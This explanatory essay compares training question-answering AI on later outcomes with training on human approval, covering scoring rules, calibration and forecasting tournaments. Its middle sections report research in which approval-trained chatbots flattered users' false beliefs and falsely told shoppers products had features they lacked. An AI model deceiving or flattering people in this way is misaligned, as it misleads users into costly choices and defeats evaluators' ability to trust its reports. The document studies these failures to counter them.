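# Training question-answering AI on what later happens instead of on what people judge

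## Scoring an answer by what happened instead of by what people believe

Outcome-based training teaches an AI system to answer questions by checking its answers against what later happens. A developer asks the system about something still open on a given date, such as whether a court will rule for the plaintiff by the end of June, and records the probability it gives. Once the outcome is known, a formula scores the probability against it, and training adjusts the system to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers don't have to wait for outcomes, because they can use events that are already over, and they mostly do. They pick events that happened after the system's training text ends and show it only material from before a cutoff date.

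The more familiar method is to ask people which answers they prefer and reward the system for giving answers of that kind. Training on outcomes works mostly the same way, but an answer has to match what happened instead of what people believe, which matters wherever people are wrong about the world.

### Training by reward

The system that answers the question (the "answerer") is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from a lot of text how to continue a passage. Given the same question several times, it produces different lines of reasoning and different answers, and reward training makes use of these differences. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) drew eight responses to each question, each ending in a probability. They scored all eight, subtracted the group's average from each score, and changed the model's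 parameters so that responses above the average became more likely and responses below it less likely. Over thousands of questions, the answerer gradually comes to produce more of the kinds of responses that score well.

Nothing in that loop fixes where the score comes from. It can come from human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of doing this for chatbots, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick one, and developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to the picks. In the common Bradley–Terry version the reward model gives each answer a number r, and the developers fit those numbers so that

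probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

An answer that people nearly always prefer gets a high r, which is then used as the score in the training loop. Alternatively, the score can come from comparing the answer with an outcome label, the record of what happened, so that it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer.

### What approval rewards

A judge who does not know the truth can only compare an answer with what he or she believes. This does little harm when judges are right, but when they share a mistake, the answer that repeats it wins comparisons, the reward model scores it higher, and the answerer learns to produce it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes two things an annotator's verdict might be evidence of: that a statement is true, or that a community believes it. The reward model is fitted only to the judges' choices, so the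 fitting cannot separate the two.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) gives a small example. A labeller prefers a risky first move to a safe one, believing the AI will play well afterwards. If that belief is false and the AI loses more often than it wins after the risky move, training on the labeller's preference produces a system that takes the risk anyway and does worse than if it had played safe.

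Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, added a user's wrong belief to factual questions and produced 128 answers to each, half agreeing with the user and half correcting the error. They scored the answers with publicly available reward models, and on roughly 30–40% of the questions the agreeing answers got the higher average reward. When they generated several answers to one of these questions and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement with the error rose with the number of answers they chose from. On the remaining questions, the same selection made agreement rarer.

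So approval favoured the truth more often than not, and the experiment doesn't show why it failed in the other cases. Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations. Raters may like a supportive answer even when they know better, or they may share the user's misconception and prefer the answer that matches it, which the paper calls self-agreement. Judges reward their own beliefs only in self-agreement, and its share of the 30–40% is unknown.

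*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported a more dramatic effect, with human evaluators' error rate on question answering rising from 42.9% to 58.5% after such training. But a later review, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs in the code that may account for much of this increase, and a corrected rerun of one experiment did not support the original claim. The reviewers do not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

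### A score that hedging cannot improve

Weather forecasters ran into a relative of this problem long before language models. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that schemes for grading forecasts drew forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out how a forecast will score than to work out the weather. His remedy was to have them state probabilities and to grade those by squared error. For a yes-or-no event, let p be the reported probability, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is (p − y)², and lower is better. (Brier himself added up the squares for both possible outcomes, so his scale runs from 0 to 2 and his figures are double the modern ones.)

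Suppose the event's true chance is q. With probability q the score is (1 − p)², and otherwise it is p². Hence

expected score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) does not contain p, so the answerer can do nothing about it; it reflects how uncertain the event is. The term (p − q)² is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. Reporting the true chance therefore gives the best expected score, and any other report costs the square of its distance from the truth. (The algebra takes q as fixed. A forecast that changes the event it is about breaks that assumption.)

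If judges believe a merger has an 80% chance of closing this year and prefer answers that match their belief, an answerer trained on their approval does best by saying 80%. If the true chance is 30%, the expected Brier score of that answer is 0.3 × 0.04 + 0.7 × 0.64 = 0.46. Saying 30% lowers it to 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. The difference of 0.25 equals (0.8 − 0.3)². Over many questions like this one, training on the outcome score moves the answerer away from the judges' belief and towards 30%.

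Squaring the distance between p and y matters because, with the plain distance as the penalty, the answerer would learn to claim certainty it does not have. If the true chance is 30%, reporting 0.3 would then have an expected penalty of 0.42, while reporting 0 would have an expected penalty of only 0.30. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's real probability, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. Brier's rule is strictly proper, while the plain distance is not proper.

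The other common choice is the log score, which is log p if the event happens and log(1 − p) if it does not. It is also strictly proper, and higher (closer to zero) is better. In the merger example, using natural logarithms, reporting 0.8 has an expected log score of about −1.19 and reporting 0.3 about −0.61. The log score and the Brier score differ sharply when an answerer gives a very low probability to an event that then happens. If the answerer said 1%, the Brier penalty is 0.98, and if it said 0.1%, the penalty is 0.998, which is hardly any worse. The log score falls from −4.6 to −6.9 over the same change. It has no lower bound, so developers usually clip probabilities just short of 0 and 1.

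Most of this theory is older than the AI systems now trained with it. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the first clear statement of the general property to a 1956 paper by McCarthy. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the idea back to Good in 1952, who also introduced the log score. Forecasting tournaments later adopted both the log score and the Brier score. Waghmare and Ziegel note that the public site Good Judgment Open grades its forecasters by the Brier score, while Metaculus uses the log score.

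### Calibration, and what "true chance" means

One event cannot show that a forecast of 70% was right. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) notes that such a forecast is calibrated only in aggregate. A forecaster is calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. In an early example of poor calibration, Brier checked 85 rain forecasts and found that it rained about half the time when forecasters had put the chance of rain at 80% or more.

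Expected calibration error measures the mismatch. The analyst sorts forecasts into bins, commonly ten of equal width, and finds the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that happened. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. Suppose an answerer makes 60 forecasts at 10% and 40 at 80%. If 6 of the first 60 events happen, the gap in that bin is 0. If 24 of the other 40 happen, which is 60%, the gap is 0.2. The expected calibration error is then 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.

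Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Gneiting and Raftery describe the goal as sharpness subject to calibration, where sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are (for a yes-or-no event, how close they are to 0 or 1). The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards both. Brier's example has ten rain forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. A constant forecast of 30% would score 0.21 on the modern scale, and the actual forecasts score less than half that.

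The "true chance" in the algebra depends on the evidence the answerer has. A clerk who has read the draft ruling and a reader of last week's newspapers should assign different probabilities to the same verdict. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a model to search a dated news archive before it forecasts. They define the best report as the probability of the outcome given the evidence the answerer has gathered. The answerer's shortfall against an ideal forecaster then splits into an information gap, from evidence it failed to find, and a reporting gap, from misjudging the evidence it had. If the evidence is fixed, a proper score can close only the reporting gap.

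The same report earns the best expected score under every proper scoring rule, but finite training runs under different rules still produce somewhat different models. Turtel and colleagues trained a separate version of one model under each of five such rules, using 7,076 questions about news events, and tested each version on 965 others.

| Version of the model | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
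|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Trained on the Brier score | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Trained on the log score | 0.165 | 0.043 |

Because 28.5% of the test events happened, a program that always answered 28.5% would have scored 0.204. The untrained model did not do much better. The five-way comparison used only one training run per rule, so the small differences between the trained versions deserve little weight, but the gain over the untrained model is more reliable.

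### Belief is no longer the label

Human belief no longer serves as the correct answer. The Brier formula contains only p and y, so if every judge in the merger example moved from 80% to 95%, no expected score would change. The answerer can still use beliefs it finds in the articles it reads as evidence, and it should rely on them to the extent that they predict events. Turtel and colleagues instruct their model to weigh expert opinion in the articles rather than treat it as settled fact.

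A later event adds information that was not available when the answerer replied. Replacing the human judge with an AI judge would not add any. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Future-as-Label* that an AI judge re-evaluates the same information the answerer had and can pass on its own biases.

Training a model on prediction market prices is a compromise between scoring by outcomes and scoring by beliefs. On a market such as Polymarket, a "yes" share pays 100 cents if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 62 cents implies a 62% chance, and anyone who thinks the chance is higher has a reason to buy. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) trained small models to match such prices. The label is still what people believe, but they have backed that belief with money.

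Levy had a good reason, since single outcomes are noisy labels. In the merger example, the event happens three times in ten, and when it does, the judges' 80% gets a better score (0.04) than the correct 30% (0.49). To measure the effect of this noise, Levy took school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage chance. Levy rewarded one model for coming close to the answer and another for coming close to a single random draw of 0 or 100, with the answer as the chance of drawing 100. After 512 examples, the first model gave the right number about 75% of the time. The second averaged about 65%, slightly worse than a control model rewarded only for correct formatting. Xu et al. describe the choice between outcomes and prices as a trade-off between variance and bias, because an outcome is authoritative but noisy, while a price is steadier but includes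 any error the traders share.

Some of the weakness in Levy's outcome-based results probably came from the training procedure. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets having divided each group's scores by their standard deviation, a common step in this kind of training. Ye and colleagues prove that subtracting the group's average leaves a proper score's target unchanged, but that dividing by the standard deviation can move it. For example, when forecasts are scattered narrowly around a correct 0.3, their Brier scores vary more than twice as widely if the event happens as if it does not. The division therefore shrinks the signal from the cases where it happens, and by the paper's formula the target falls from 0.30 to about 0.16. Fixing this would still leave the noise in single outcomes, which the answerer needs many resolved questions to average out.

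### Where people remain

People still choose the questions, and they can only choose ones that a later event will settle. They also write the resolution criteria, the rules for which events count as which answer, by what date and according to what source. A resolver, which may be a person, a vote or a program that people set up, then applies those criteria to the record, sometimes amid dispute.

One question in Turtel and colleagues' data asks whether a summit between India and Russia would confirm a new rupee–ruble payment system by January 15, 2026. To count as confirmation, the official text must show that the system is ready for use or being deployed; a system still "under discussion" does not count. Somebody had to choose this question and set these criteria. A resolver then had to read a diplomatic communiqué and decide whether it met them, and that decision became the 1 or the 0 in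 the formula.

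## A shopping adviser rated before and after the customer sees the product

Shopping is convenient for comparing approval with outcomes, because the customer asks for something specific and either gets it or doesn't. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers. Some chatbots learned from ratings that customers gave right after the conversation, and others from ratings given once customers knew what they had bought, which the paper calls hindsight feedback.

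### The shop

Each conversation is about three items of one product type, such as televisions. Each item has a price and eight features, which the shop's list marks as present, absent or not specified. The chatbot has the whole list, but the customer sees at most the prices. The customer requires one feature, such as 8K resolution, and so has to ask the chatbot about it. At the end, the customer buys one of the three items or leaves.

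The list lets the researchers compute how much good the advice did. Leaving without a purchase scores 0, and buying an item that lacks the required feature scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price the customer paid. If the shop has 8K televisions at $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the more expensive one scores 0.77.

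During training, another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It talked to the chatbots of two shops, made a choice in each, and then picked the shop whose service was more satisfactory. In the hindsight version, it received a description of how the purchase had turned out before picking a shop. This description covered only the item it had bought under "partial hindsight" and everything under "oracle hindsight".

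The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each kind of adviser and used them to train two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, with two standard algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses a reward model to score new answers, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a reward model.

With immediate feedback, ratings went up during training while the benefit to the customer went down. Llama-2-7B trained with PPO ended with an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, and an average benefit of −0.71. No purchase can score below −1, so at least 71% of customers must have bought something that lacked the feature they asked for. With partial hindsight, the average rating was 0.41, but the average benefit was 0.18. With DPO, the average benefit was −0.51 with immediate feedback and 0.18 with partial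 hindsight. Versions of the experiment with restaurant recommendations and online courses showed a similar contrast.

### Two hundred real customers

Simulated customers might be unusually gullible, so Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people online. Half consulted a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half consulted one trained with partial hindsight. Both chatbots were trained using DPO. Participants picked questions from a short menu, read answers the chatbot had generated beforehand, decided what to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, buyers chose whether to keep or return the item, and these choices gave the regret rate.

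| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The ratings customers gave before seeing the product hardly differed between the two chatbots. But customers of the first chatbot would on average have done better to buy nothing, and their initial ratings had no significant correlation with how well they did. The study used only ten shopping scenarios and nobody spent their own money, so the exact figures may not carry over to real shops. The differences are large enough that their direction is fairly reliable.

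False claims account for much of the damage. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, used the same shop to count how often a chatbot claimed that the cheapest item had the feature the customer wanted. These are the figures for Llama-3-8B before and after training on immediate satisfaction:

| What the shop's list showed | Claimed the feature, before | Claimed the feature, after |
|---|---|---|
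| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The trained chatbot still had the correct information. The researchers asked it about the same facts in multiple-choice questions and measured the probability it assigned to each answer. These probabilities had deteriorated much less than its statements to customers, which no longer reliably matched them. Training on approval therefore mostly changed what the chatbot reported and had less effect on what it could work out from the list.

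### Why an early rating can be influenced

A customer who rates the chatbot at the end of the conversation doesn't own the television yet. The rating therefore rests on the customer's own forecast of how the purchase will turn out, and most of the information behind that forecast came from the chatbot. In simplified form, the argument in *RLHS* compares two sums over the ways the product might turn out:

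rating at once = sum of b(s) × U(s)

rating after the outcome, on average = sum of P(s) × U(s)

Here U(s) is what the purchase is worth to the customer if the product turns out to be s. After the conversation, the customer believes the chance of s is b(s), while the real chance is P(s). For any given purchase, the chatbot's words can change b but not P.

Suppose the list doesn't specify a television's resolution, and one in five such televisions is 8K. Buying it is worth 1 to the customer if it is 8K and −1 if it isn't, so the expected benefit is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. If the chatbot claims the television is 8K and the customer becomes 95% sure, the customer expects a benefit of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 and rates the chatbot accordingly. If the chatbot admits that the resolution is unknown, the customer leaves without buying, which is worth 0. Claiming 8K therefore scores higher than the honest answer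 when customers rate immediately (0.9 against 0), but lower on average when they rate after seeing the television (−0.6 against 0).

Waiting helps only if the customer waits long enough for the consequences to show. Liang and colleagues put a bound on this. Let each later step count γ times as much as the one before, and let R be the gap between the best and worst possible benefit in one step. After N steps, the consequences still to come can change the comparison between two chatbots by at most

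γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the bound is 9 at the start, about 3.1 after ten steps and under 0.05 after fifty. A customer can see a television's resolution as soon as they switch it on, but might need years to find out whether a course led to a better job. The bound also assumes that customers correctly value what they have seen so far.

### An earlier experiment with reading questions

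Before the shop study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) had reported a gap between approval and correctness, though its code later turned out to contain major bugs. The model answered questions about stories of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its answers, and human evaluators had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. In a second task, evaluators had ten minutes to check a computer program.

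Training raised approval by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the reading questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programs, but correctness barely improved. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model for reading, from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other, and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs.

In their ICLR Blogposts review, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the reading questions could not be answered. The reward model never saw the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. When the reviewers supplied the full stories, used a newer model and made some smaller changes, training on approval raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

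The original authors replied that limited information is part of realistic human evaluation. That is a fair point about raters who have three minutes and a long document, but it doesn't explain why the model being trained should also lack the story. The reviewers reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how much of the effect on human evaluators would remain after the fixes.

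The corrected rerun and the shop study can be reconciled, because approval improved accuracy when the judge could check the answer against the story and encouraged false claims when the customer could check nothing. The shop study also avoids the reading experiment's worst flaw, since its chatbot had the facts and did not need to bluff. But its customers had no review sites or manufacturer's page to consult, so developers whose raters can look things up should probably expect less harm than the −0.71 measured there.

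People act on chatbots' advice outside the laboratory. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following AI advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. It also cites an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications, so users are not as credulous as the simulated customers may have been.

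The same gap seems to appear in personal advice, where there is no product list to check answers against. In experiments with 1,604 participants, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people rated flattering answers as better and trusted the flattering model more, although it left them less inclined to act considerately towards others. This change in intentions is weaker evidence than whether a purchase meets the customer's requirement.

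### A later rating is still a rating

A developer can train a model on a rating given immediately, a rating given after the outcome, or the outcome itself. Only training on the outcome itself requires no rater's opinion. Examples include scoring forecasts with a proper scoring rule and training a model on resolved news events. In the shop, the outcome is the benefit computed from the list. Liang and colleagues used this benefit to evaluate their chatbots but still trained them on judgments of satisfaction.

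In one of the paper's failure cases, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and a chatbot trained with partial hindsight named only the $950 model as suitable, although a $770 model had them too. The customer bought the $950 model, which did have adjustable racks, and so would have had no reason to complain afterwards. The computed benefit was 770/950, or 0.81, but a customer who saw only the dishwasher they bought could not have noticed the missing 0.19. Oracle hindsight would have revealed the omission, but real shoppers rarely find out about everything they passed over.

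People can also misread consequences they have seen. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such distortion got more thumbs-up than the baseline.

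The researchers also found about 50 cases in which users had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by the AI. Many of these users soon regretted it, and a later rating would reflect that regret. In about 50 other cases, users had come to believe conspiracy theories and acted on them, sometimes ending relationships or losing money. Most of them went on believing, and many would presumably have praised the advice if asked to rate it in hindsight. The method detects regret only if the user voices it in the same conversation, so these cases don't show which reaction is more common.

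### What a simulated outcome leaves unproven

Real consequences take time to appear, and it would be unethical to let people suffer bad ones just to collect ratings. *RLHS* therefore uses a "world model", a language model that predicts what happens after the purchase. If the conversation is left out of the world model's prompt, the predictions may still be wrong, but the chatbot can't improve its score by using sales talk to make them more optimistic. When Liang and colleagues replaced the 70-billion-parameter world model with the chatbot's own much smaller one, the benefit under PPO fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

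This is good evidence that hindsight removes a reason to mislead the customer, but much weaker evidence that simulated outcomes can replace real ones. If a world model wrongly predicts that a herbal remedy cures insomnia, a chatbot that recommends the remedy will get good hindsight ratings throughout training. The shop experiment could not reveal such an error, because its list already specified what each product was like. In the news-based training of Turtel and colleagues, the labels come from what really happened, whereas a simulation adds no new evidence about the world.

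The simulated customer also needs checking. In a separate test, 30 people judged each of ten scenarios, and the AI's preferred shop matched the majority's every time. That is encouraging, but a judge that agreed with the majority only 80% of the time would still match it in all ten scenarios in about one test in nine. The study with 200 people is more convincing, since real people gave the ratings and the product list supplied the outcomes. But it tested the finished chatbots in the setting where a simulation is easiest to get right, and *RLHS* acknowledges that consequences that unfold over many stages would need a more elaborate simulation.

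### Help with no outcome except the user's judgment

For some requests, no later event shows how well the assistant did. If somebody asks for a warmer tone in a condolence letter, their opinion of the new version is the best available measure of success, so it makes sense to train on it.

Ignoring such opinions has a cost, which Wen and colleagues ran into when they trained their models on correctness alone. The models got more answers right, but approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the reading questions, the reward covered the choice of answer and not the explanation, so the explanations stayed unconvincing and evaluators often marked themselves as unsure. (This experiment used the same flawed code, though the problem with the explanations follows from the reward itself.)

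Clarity is a less clear-cut case than tone, because people act on explanations. A score based on the customer's purchase penalises a true but confusing answer if it leads the customer to buy the wrong television. Judging by first ratings, hindsight training also didn't make the shopping chatbot noticeably less pleasant (3.69, compared with 3.74 without it). Where only tone is at stake, a developer could ask raters to compare answers that make the same factual claims, so that they can't favour an answer because it contains a welcome but false claim.

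## Forecasting tournaments with human and AI entrants

Outcome-based training copies forecasting tournaments, which researchers set up to find out who is good at predicting events. Harford's account in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) begins in the 1980s, when the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. They could not all be right, and their credentials didn't show who was. A tournament shows who predicts well by giving everyone the same questions and scoring their predictions.

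### From question to score

"Will July 2026 be the warmest July on record?" is a typical tournament question. The organisers write resolution criteria, which must name the temperature record to consult because climate agencies keep separate records that can rank months differently. Entrants submit probabilities and can usually revise them until the question closes. After July, a resolver looks up the figure and enters 1 for yes or 0 for no. A proper scoring rule turns each forecast into a score, and the organisers rank the entrants by their scores over many questions.

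Organisers record the date of every forecast, because a question about what will happen by the end of July is much easier to answer on 30 July than on 1 June. They either compare forecasts made at the same time or average each entrant's score over the days the question was open.

Asking about the future also prevents leakage. Epoch AI, a research organisation, points out that a model cannot have learned the answer in training if nobody knows it yet. Developers who test a model on past events ("backtesting") cannot be sure of this. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites the risk of leakage as a reason to doubt several papers' claims that AI had beaten top forecasters. Many of those papers report problems with leakage themselves.

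### The Good Judgment Project

The best-known tournament ran from September 2011 to 2015. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, had several research teams compete to forecast geopolitical events. Knowledge (XXG), a mirror of an online encyclopedia, puts the number of questions at around 100 to 150 a year, which makes roughly 500 in total. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited talented amateurs instead of specialists. According to the podcast *Predicting the Future Is Possible. 'Superforecasters' Know How* (2021), they were ordinary citizens who received some training and gave their forecasts as probabilities from 0 to 100 percent.

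Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe the results in their book *Superforecasting* (2015). The project's combined forecasts beat those of a control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. Each year the researchers gave the most accurate 2% of their volunteers the title of superforecaster, and about 70% of these stayed in the top group the following year. If the rankings had been pure luck, only about 2% would have done so. (Some of the persistence may come from the researchers' decision to put superforecasters in teams with each other.)

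### Bots against professionals

Metaculus, a public forecasting site, runs a tournament series called FutureEval for bots, programs that research and answer questions on their own. In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions. Metaculus compares the combined forecasts of the ten best bots with the combined forecasts of ten professional forecasters.

The comparison uses a version of the log score. For a yes-or-no question,

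head-to-head score = 100 × ln(p_bots / p_pros)

where p_bots and p_pros are the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. The result is averaged over all questions, so 0 means the teams did equally well and a negative number means the professionals did better.

Suppose an event has an 80% chance and the professionals say exactly that. If the bots say 50%, they score −47 when the event happens and +92 when it doesn't, which averages out at about −19. If they say 77%, the average is −0.26. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the bot team's scores cover almost exactly this range:

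| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 |

The intervals up to spring come from Metaculus's own analyses, including *FutureEval Spring Results*. The summer interval is a rough calculation from that season's p-value of 0.935, which means that two equally accurate teams would show a gap of at least 0.26 about 93% of the time. The actual teams may still differ in accuracy, since a real gap of several points in either direction would also fit the data. But the spring interval rules out a gap close to the one a year earlier.

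People still look better in the individual rankings. In summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. Most bots are much weaker than the leading ones, and a team made up of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08.

### Parity on ForecastBench, with some objections

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5, which had a Brier score of 0.101. By July 2026, the institute had changed its assessment and published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

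The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent material, collects forecasts from several models and has another model produce the final forecast from their reasoning. A test of whether it was as accurate as the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so there was no good reason to think it was worse. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. As with FutureEval, the tests detected no difference, but that doesn't show that there is none.

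The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and the AI systems have since answered other questions. A plain Brier score would favor whoever got easier questions, so the institute adjusts scores for difficulty, though it acknowledges that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. *The copier line* reports that the superforecasters' published index fell by 4.7 points in four months, although their adjusted score had not changed, because the anchor used for rescaling had moved. Readers should therefore compare entrants on the same date rather than follow one entrant's index over time.

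ForecastBench has "dataset" questions, which programs generate from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, and "market" questions, which come from forecasting platforms. AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and in July Cassi's system became the first to rank above the median superforecaster forecast on market questions. The institute considers the second result more significant because market questions more often require judgment about unusual events.

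Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disagrees. Its *Not So Fast* points out that one of the institute's example market questions is whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which hardly tests geopolitical judgment. A more serious objection is that entrants can see the market price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, so it did little more than copy them. *The copier line* adds that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it.

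Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. A system that copies a good crowd can match superforecasters on market questions without being able to forecast by itself. Dataset questions have no market price to copy, so the result on those questions is harder to dismiss, although they suit a program that can look up large amounts of data.

### The Metaculus Cup

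In the Metaculus Cup, bots and people compete in the same ranking. A forecaster's score on each question is 100 times the difference between their log score and the average log score of the others, and these scores are added up over the tournament. A forecaster who does about as well as the others ends up around 0. A skipped question also counts as 0, so a good forecaster benefits from answering every question, which is easier for a bot than for a person.

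*Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) gives the standings for the summer 2026 Cup on 20 August, before it had finished. A bot called laertes led with 661 points. Two people came next, with 621 and 588, followed by bots from Cassi (557) and Mantic (533). Bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company that came third in the spring Cup, but he is cautious about the results and compares them to exhibition matches. By November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) counted the Cup among the contests in which AI equals or beats the best human forecasters.

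The bots may have succeeded partly because they can do so much research. For one Cup question, Preseen's bot worked through Ethiopian election results published as PDFs in Amharic. De Neufville estimates a model can do in half an hour what would take him a week, and he now thinks intuitive judgment matters less in forecasting than he used to believe.

### How good the crowds are

Tournaments and markets also combine their participants' forecasts into one. Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues compared these combined forecasts with outcomes in a study published in *PNAS* in October 2026, after a preprint called *The knowability of the future*. They used about a million resolved questions and contracts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covering twelve subject areas and periods from hours to years. Overall, events that the crowds gave a probability of p% happened about p% of the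 time.

The platforms' forecasts matched outcomes less well in some of the areas that matter most. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), a news report on the study, the platforms overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated those involving elections. A model trained to match market prices would also learn to overestimate the chance of war, while training on outcomes would push its estimates down.

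The economist Alex Tabarrok was impressed by the overall result, and wrote in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026) that you "can't beat that". Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, found the enthusiasm annoying. Like the forecaster who says 30% every morning, a market that gave every team in a league without draws a 50% chance would be perfectly calibrated but useless. He prefers the Brier score, which can be split into three parts:

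Brier score = calibration error − separation + uncertainty

In the earlier example, 6 of the 60 forecasts at 10% came true, as did 24 of the 40 at 80%. The calibration error is the average squared gap between forecasts and frequencies. Only the 80% group has a gap, so the error is 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.016. Separation is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency of 30%, which is 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.3)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.3)² = 0.06. Uncertainty depends only on the events, and is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The Brier score is therefore 0.016 − 0.06 + 0.21 = 0.166. In Decker's league, the market whose forecast is always 50% has zero calibration error and zero separation.

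NEWSru.co.il also reports that the crowds were already well calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life. They became more accurate as the event approached, mainly because they got better at separating what would happen from what would not.

On this stricter test, Decker found that the markets consistently had better Brier scores than the other forecasts he tried, except for sports-betting odds, which also come from markets. He then looked at traders who won a bet by luck and put their winnings into other contracts, and found that the extra money did not change accuracy in the short run. He notes that the prospect of a large market may still attract better forecasters.

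### Forecasts of AI progress

The best forecasters have a worse record on AI. Alexander writes that top human and AI superforecasters have underestimated its progress every year. His example is a forecast from summer 2026 that gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous open problems in mathematics, within the year. AI's progress at forecasting is another example. In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one to two. Bastani and colleagues quoted both in October of that year, and nine months later their institute announced that AI had probably matched top forecasters.

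The crowds in the *PNAS* study made the opposite error on technology in general, setting the odds too high. A forecaster who had learned from that record to lower the odds on technology questions would have done even worse on AI.

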